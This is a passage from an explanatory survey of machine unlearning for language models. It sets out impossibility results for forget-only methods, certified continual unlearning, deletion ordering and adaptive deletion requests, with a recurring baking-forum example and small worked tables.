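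They also point out that removal doesn't guarantee suppression. A model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something like him by generalising from other material. Similarly, if other members had quoted Bob's address, a perfectly retrained model could still give it out. A filter could block the address even where exact unlearning doesn't.

CURaTE and ICCU are better described as access control than as unlearning. They leave the weights unchanged, and they behave differently from the retain model, which was never trained on the data to be forgotten. Many weight edits also fail to remove knowledge, but that is a reason to doubt those edits, not to count a refusal as removal. A hosted service can apply this kind of access control within seconds while it prepares a slower removal.

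Some researchers now try to combine erasure and refusal in one method. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) trains the model to erase the unwanted knowledge and adds a refusal step when the model is used. Both parts rely on an "energy" score that estimates whether the model has knowledge relevant to a question. The refusal step is meant to prevent the unstable answers that erasure alone tends to produce. If the refusal fails, the erasure is meant to leave less knowledge for an attacker to find.

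## Do theoretical results rule out a method that does everything?

Every method described so far falls short of the retain model in some respect. Better engineering may close some of those gaps, but recent proofs show that no method that works only from the current model and the forget set can close the others.

### Two training orders, one target

Developers train language models in stages, and two models trained on the same data in different orders end up with different weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one unlearning procedure can make both models match the same retrained model. They call a method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as plain gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO do. An unlearned model meets their standard, retrain equivalence, if the average squared difference between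 its predictions and the retrained model's is at most ε.

The theorem covers gradient ascent on linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Two models each train on two datasets in turn, with a penalty that keeps the weights near their values from the previous stage. The data come from continuous distributions, so exact coincidences have probability zero. No forgotten input is a combination of the others, and there are at least as many test inputs as forgotten ones. Both models then unlearn with the same step size η for the same number of steps.

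Let the matrix X hold the k forgotten inputs as rows, and let y hold their answers. One step of gradient ascent adds (2η/k)·Xᵀ(Xθ − y) to the weights θ. If we subtract one model's update from the other's, y cancels out, and the difference between the models after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)·XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀.

Each step therefore stretches the difference along the directions of the forgotten inputs and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the initial difference Δ₀ has a nonzero component along those directions. That component grows exponentially, and so does the gap between the two models' predictions. If both models were within ε of the retrained model, they would be within 4ε of each other. After enough steps the gap exceeds 4ε, so at least one model is not within ε of the retrained model.

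A model with one parameter, θ, shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts how many hours a dough needs to rise by multiplying the dough's weight in kilograms by θ. Bob's post reports one hour for a kilogram, and everyone else's posts report three. θ starts at zero, and each stage of training moves it halfway to the value in the new data. Each step of gradient ascent then increases θ's distance from Bob's value of 1 by ten per cent.

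| | Bob's post learned first | Bob's post learned last |
|---|---|---|
| θ after training | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| After 7 steps of unlearning | 2.46 | 1.49 |
| After 20 steps | 6.05 | 2.68 |
| Retrained without Bob | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Seven unlearning steps bring the model that learned Bob's post last almost exactly to the target. The other model is already past the target before unlearning starts, and each step moves it further away.

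The exponential growth is less informative than it looks. Gradient ascent can raise the loss without limit, so even a single model would eventually move far from any fixed target. The more useful finding is that the right stopping point depends on the training order, and sometimes there isn't one. At least one unlearned model would still miss even if each had its own target. One could argue for separate targets when several stages of data remain, because retraining on them in a different order gives a different model. But those targets stay fixed while the unlearned models move apart.

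### What happens in language models

The theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, so Yu and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last, and kept the other three stages in the order listed. They then made every model unlearn the refusals.

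The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after one pass through the forget set. The score is the fall in the average log probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting.

| When the model learned the refusals | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

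Models forgot material least when they had just learned it, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. Yu and colleagues report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their table shows two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. If the effect holds for a model trained on forum posts, a fixed number of unlearning steps would remove less of last week's posts than of posts from three years ago.

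The training order also affected what the models kept. On the two largest models, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Some models that had given nearly identical predictions before unlearning diverged within a few steps, so testing a model beforehand would not reveal which kind it was. The models can't all match a retrained one, but Yu and colleagues didn't compare any of them with one, so we don't know which came closest.

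In a smaller experiment, they taught Llama-3.2-3B three answers to each of 40 unsafe questions: a refusal and two differently worded openings that agreed to help. They tried all six orders of teaching the answers, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the helpful wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely, which they call superficial forgetting. In the two orders where the model had learned the removed wording first, the other helpful wording also became less likely. With only 40 questions and one model, this is weak evidence that how deeply a model forgets may also depend on the order of its earlier training, which the developer may not know.

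### When the weights don't hold the answer

Yu and colleagues' proof leaves open whether a better local method could succeed. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) consider every possible rule that receives only the trained model and the forget set, including randomized ones.

Suppose a model stores a single number, the lowest oven temperature at which any member's loaf browned. Bob's loaf browned at 180 degrees. The next lowest temperature might be 190 or 230, but the model stores 180 in both cases. When Bob leaves, the correct new value is that next lowest temperature. The rule receives the same input whether it is 190 or 230, so it has to treat both cases alike. If it outputs 210, it is 20 degrees off either way.

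This problem gets worse as the number of datasets that could have produced the same model grows. Suppose 100 datasets give the same trained model, but retraining after the deletion gives a clearly different model for each. The rule's probabilities of producing these 100 retrained models sum to at most one, so it produces at least one of them with probability 0.01 or less, although retraining would produce that model almost every time. In the (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning with δ = 0, ε must then be at least about log 100, or 4.6. For one standard linear classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, Radić and colleagues prove that no finite ε works for all datasets and requests if the rule must also leave a model nearly unchanged when nobody asks for a deletion.

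A model can escape this limit by memorising more. If there are 1,000 loaves and a million possible temperatures, the lowest temperature carries about 10 bits of information about the data. To support the deletion of any 100 loaves, the model would need roughly 100 times as much. Language models memorise far more than a single threshold, but Radić and colleagues' bounds are for simple learners, so we can't use them to determine whether language models memorise enough. The forum's model still faces the same difficulty. How much sourdough knowledge it should keep after an expert leaves depends on what the other members wrote, and her posts don't contain that.

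### What escapes these limits

Yu and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method for models trained in stages can match retraining if it uses only gradients from the forget set and needs no knowledge of the training history. They exclude from this result methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or rely on a certified procedure with more access.

Using retained data can bring a formal guarantee. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model on the retain set and add random noise, which gradually hides where the weights started. But requiring the guarantee to hold for any starting weights can limit the method's speed, as a thought experiment in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) illustrates. If the procedure always takes the same number of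 steps, one could start it from an untrained model and still get one about as good as a retrained model, so it can't be much faster than retraining. The paper calls this a structural tension and not a strict impossibility, since a slightly worse model may take far less time to train.

The other way to avoid these limits is to keep training history, as sharded retraining does by saving weights. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) combines the retain set with auxiliary information saved during training. With this method, the forum could erase a member's posts immediately instead of keeping them until the model has unlearned them.

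### Certified unlearning in a model that keeps learning

A forum's model also keeps learning from new posts between deletions. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, work out what a guarantee costs in this situation. Their model learns one task after another, and after each task somebody may ask it to remove any earlier ones. For the forum, a task could be a month of posts. On each new task, the model minimises

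average loss on the new task + (λ/2)·‖w − w_previous‖²,

where w stands for the weights. A large λ keeps the model close to what it knew before.

Certified continual unlearning requires the (ε, δ) inequalities to hold after every task and for every history of requests. These inequalities compare the published model with one trained on the remaining tasks in their original order, with noise added to both. The standard therefore depends on the training order, which the method has access to.

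Hu and colleagues divide the error on the retained tasks into two parts:

total excess error = unlearning loss + continual-learning error.

The unlearning loss is how much worse the published model does than the retrained one. The continual-learning error is how much worse the retrained model does than the best single model for all those tasks. If the best model's loss is 0.20, the retrained model's is 0.26 and the published model's is 0.31, then the unlearning loss is 0.05 and the continual-learning error is 0.06.

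One way to unlearn is to leave the weights alone, let later training overwrite the old task, and cover what remains with noise. Hu and colleagues prove that the remaining influence of a deleted task is at most

(L/λ) · ρᵍ, with ρ = λ/(λ + μ),

where g is the number of retained tasks learned since, L limits how steep the loss can be and μ is its smallest curvature. The table sets L and μ to 1.

| λ | ρ | Deleting the newest task (g = 0) | Deleting a task with ten since (g = 10) |
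|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.039 |

With a small λ, ten later tasks almost erase the deleted one, but they also erase much of what the model learned from everyone else at that time. A large λ preserves both. This is the trade-off in the paper's title, and it means the best λ for remembering can be quite different from the best λ for deleting. For recent tasks, a larger λ lowers the bound, because the model's parameters changed less when it learned them. In neural networks, the loss can also curve downwards. When it does, μ is negative and ρ is greater than 1, so the bound grows with every later task.

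The alternative is to remove the task's effect directly. Hu and colleagues store each task's weight change and an estimate of the loss curvature (the Hessian). From these they estimate how a deleted task's change affected the later updates, an indirect effect that gradient ascent ignores, and subtract the result. They tested both approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small images that they divided into 30 tasks, and trained only the last three layers of a network. The error below is the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights.

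| Method | Seconds | Peak memory (MB) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 951 | 932 | 0 |
| Later training and noise only | 261 | 974 | 0.084 |
| Detailed curvature estimate | 269 | 5,679 | 0.009 |
| One curvature value per weight | 284 | 1,130 | 0.009 |
| One value per weight, recent tasks only | 278 | 1,114 | 0.045 |

With noise added for the guarantee, the curvature methods kept accuracy close to that of retraining.

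Scaling this up to language models would be difficult. The trained layers had about 420,000 weights. In a model with eight billion weights, storing a curvature value and a weight change for each weight, at two bytes per value, would take 32 gigabytes per task, or 1.9 terabytes after 60 months. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so all else being equal, it would be about 138 times as large.

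The order of requests also affects the error. When Hu and colleagues deleted the same tasks in two orders, the final error was about twice as large in the order where some requests targeted tasks learned before the previous deletion. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a backlog of requests that a developer can process in any order. Ten requests can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, even if each request is one simple gradient step, so no known method does it efficiently for long backlogs. But if each update shrinks the differences left by earlier ones, only the last few requests matter much. Merging separately trained adapters avoids this problem, but all the adapters start from one original model, whose training order still matters.

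### When people react to the model

Guarantees for a stream of requests often assume that the requests don't depend on the model. But a person may ask for deletion because the model has just repeated her address. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, call requests adaptive if they respond to earlier updates, and nonadaptive if the whole sequence is fixed before the first update. In their example, someone sees no problem at first but asks for deletion weeks later, after updates for other people have made the model repeat her data. If the company had processed all requests in one batch and then published the weights, her request would have come too late.

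They also consider people who coordinate their requests, such as a writers' guild that votes to withdraw all its members' novels. In tests on image classifiers, deleting the examples that contributed most to the model did clearly more damage than deleting random ones. The main tests of FIT, ALKN and O3 used lists of requests that didn't depend on the model.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that adaptive requests can defeat even sharded retraining, which is exact for requests that don't depend on the model. Suppose that two members have posted each of 300 recipes and that the forum divides the posts at random among three models. Each model is trained only on its own share, and the forum gives an answer only when two models give the same one. The two copies of a recipe land in different models two thirds of the time, so the forum can answer questions about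 roughly 200 recipes. Everyone whose recipe the forum can reproduce then asks for its deletion. Both copies of each remaining recipe are in the same model, so the forum can't answer questions about any of the roughly 100 that remain. After a full retrain, which would divide the remaining posts afresh, it could answer questions about roughly 67 of them.

The guarantee fails because the deletions now depend on the random division of the posts. Deterministic methods avoid this problem, as do methods that make all their random choices after the request. For other methods, Gupta and colleagues prove that differential privacy restores the guarantee if it limits what the published answers reveal about the random choices made in training. They concede that the constants in their theorem are too large to be useful in most realistic settings, but in their experiments, modest noise during training stopped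 their own attack.

Even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) illustrates this with a "model" that just adds up its data. One database contains −2, −1 and 2, and another contains −2, 1 and 2. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves; otherwise, everyone with a positive number leaves. The first database then has a sum of 2 and the second a sum of −2. Anyone who knows how people react can tell from the new sum whether the deleted record was −1 or 1. Similarly, if the forum's model revealed that Bob had coeliac disease and other coeliac members left in alarm, the retrained model's new inability to answer questions about gluten-free baking could still point to his condition.

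They also prove that a method with a hidden internal state can meet the usual guarantee for each published model and still reveal a deleted record over many releases. Hu and colleagues' noise-only method has such a state, because it adds noise to the published copy and leaves the internal model unchanged. However, Hu and colleagues also offer a version that protects the internal model.

Chourasia and Shah would therefore forbid hidden states and compare the unlearned model with any model that could not have depended on the deleted record, even if that model differs from a retrained one. To withstand adaptive requests, the published models must also reveal little about the remaining records. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Radić and colleagues' result that a model must memorise more about its training data to unlearn without access to that data.

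### Are the four demands contradictory?

Full retraining shows that the demands don't contradict one another in principle. It works for any kind of data, keeps the model useful, and leaves nothing of the deleted data to recover. It fails only on efficiency. A certified method would also resist recovery, because its model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one, and fine-tuning or quantizing both in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. The conflict between too much and too little parameter drift therefore comes from particular updates, not from the task.

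The theorems rule out the strictest combination, in which a method works on any model with no knowledge of its training, is given only the forget set, and provably matches retraining after every request. Xu and colleagues ask for less. Forget Degree and Retain Utility compare only average scores, so the theorems don't rule out a perfect score on PCH, even after 300 requests.

A long stream of requests still limits some designs. COP, for example, runs out of protected directions if it never starts over. But most of the impossibility results assume that the method can't use the retained data, and a forum has its remaining members' posts in its own database. Using them mainly takes computing time. A company that removes web pages from somebody else's open model usually has no such data, so these results constrain it much more.
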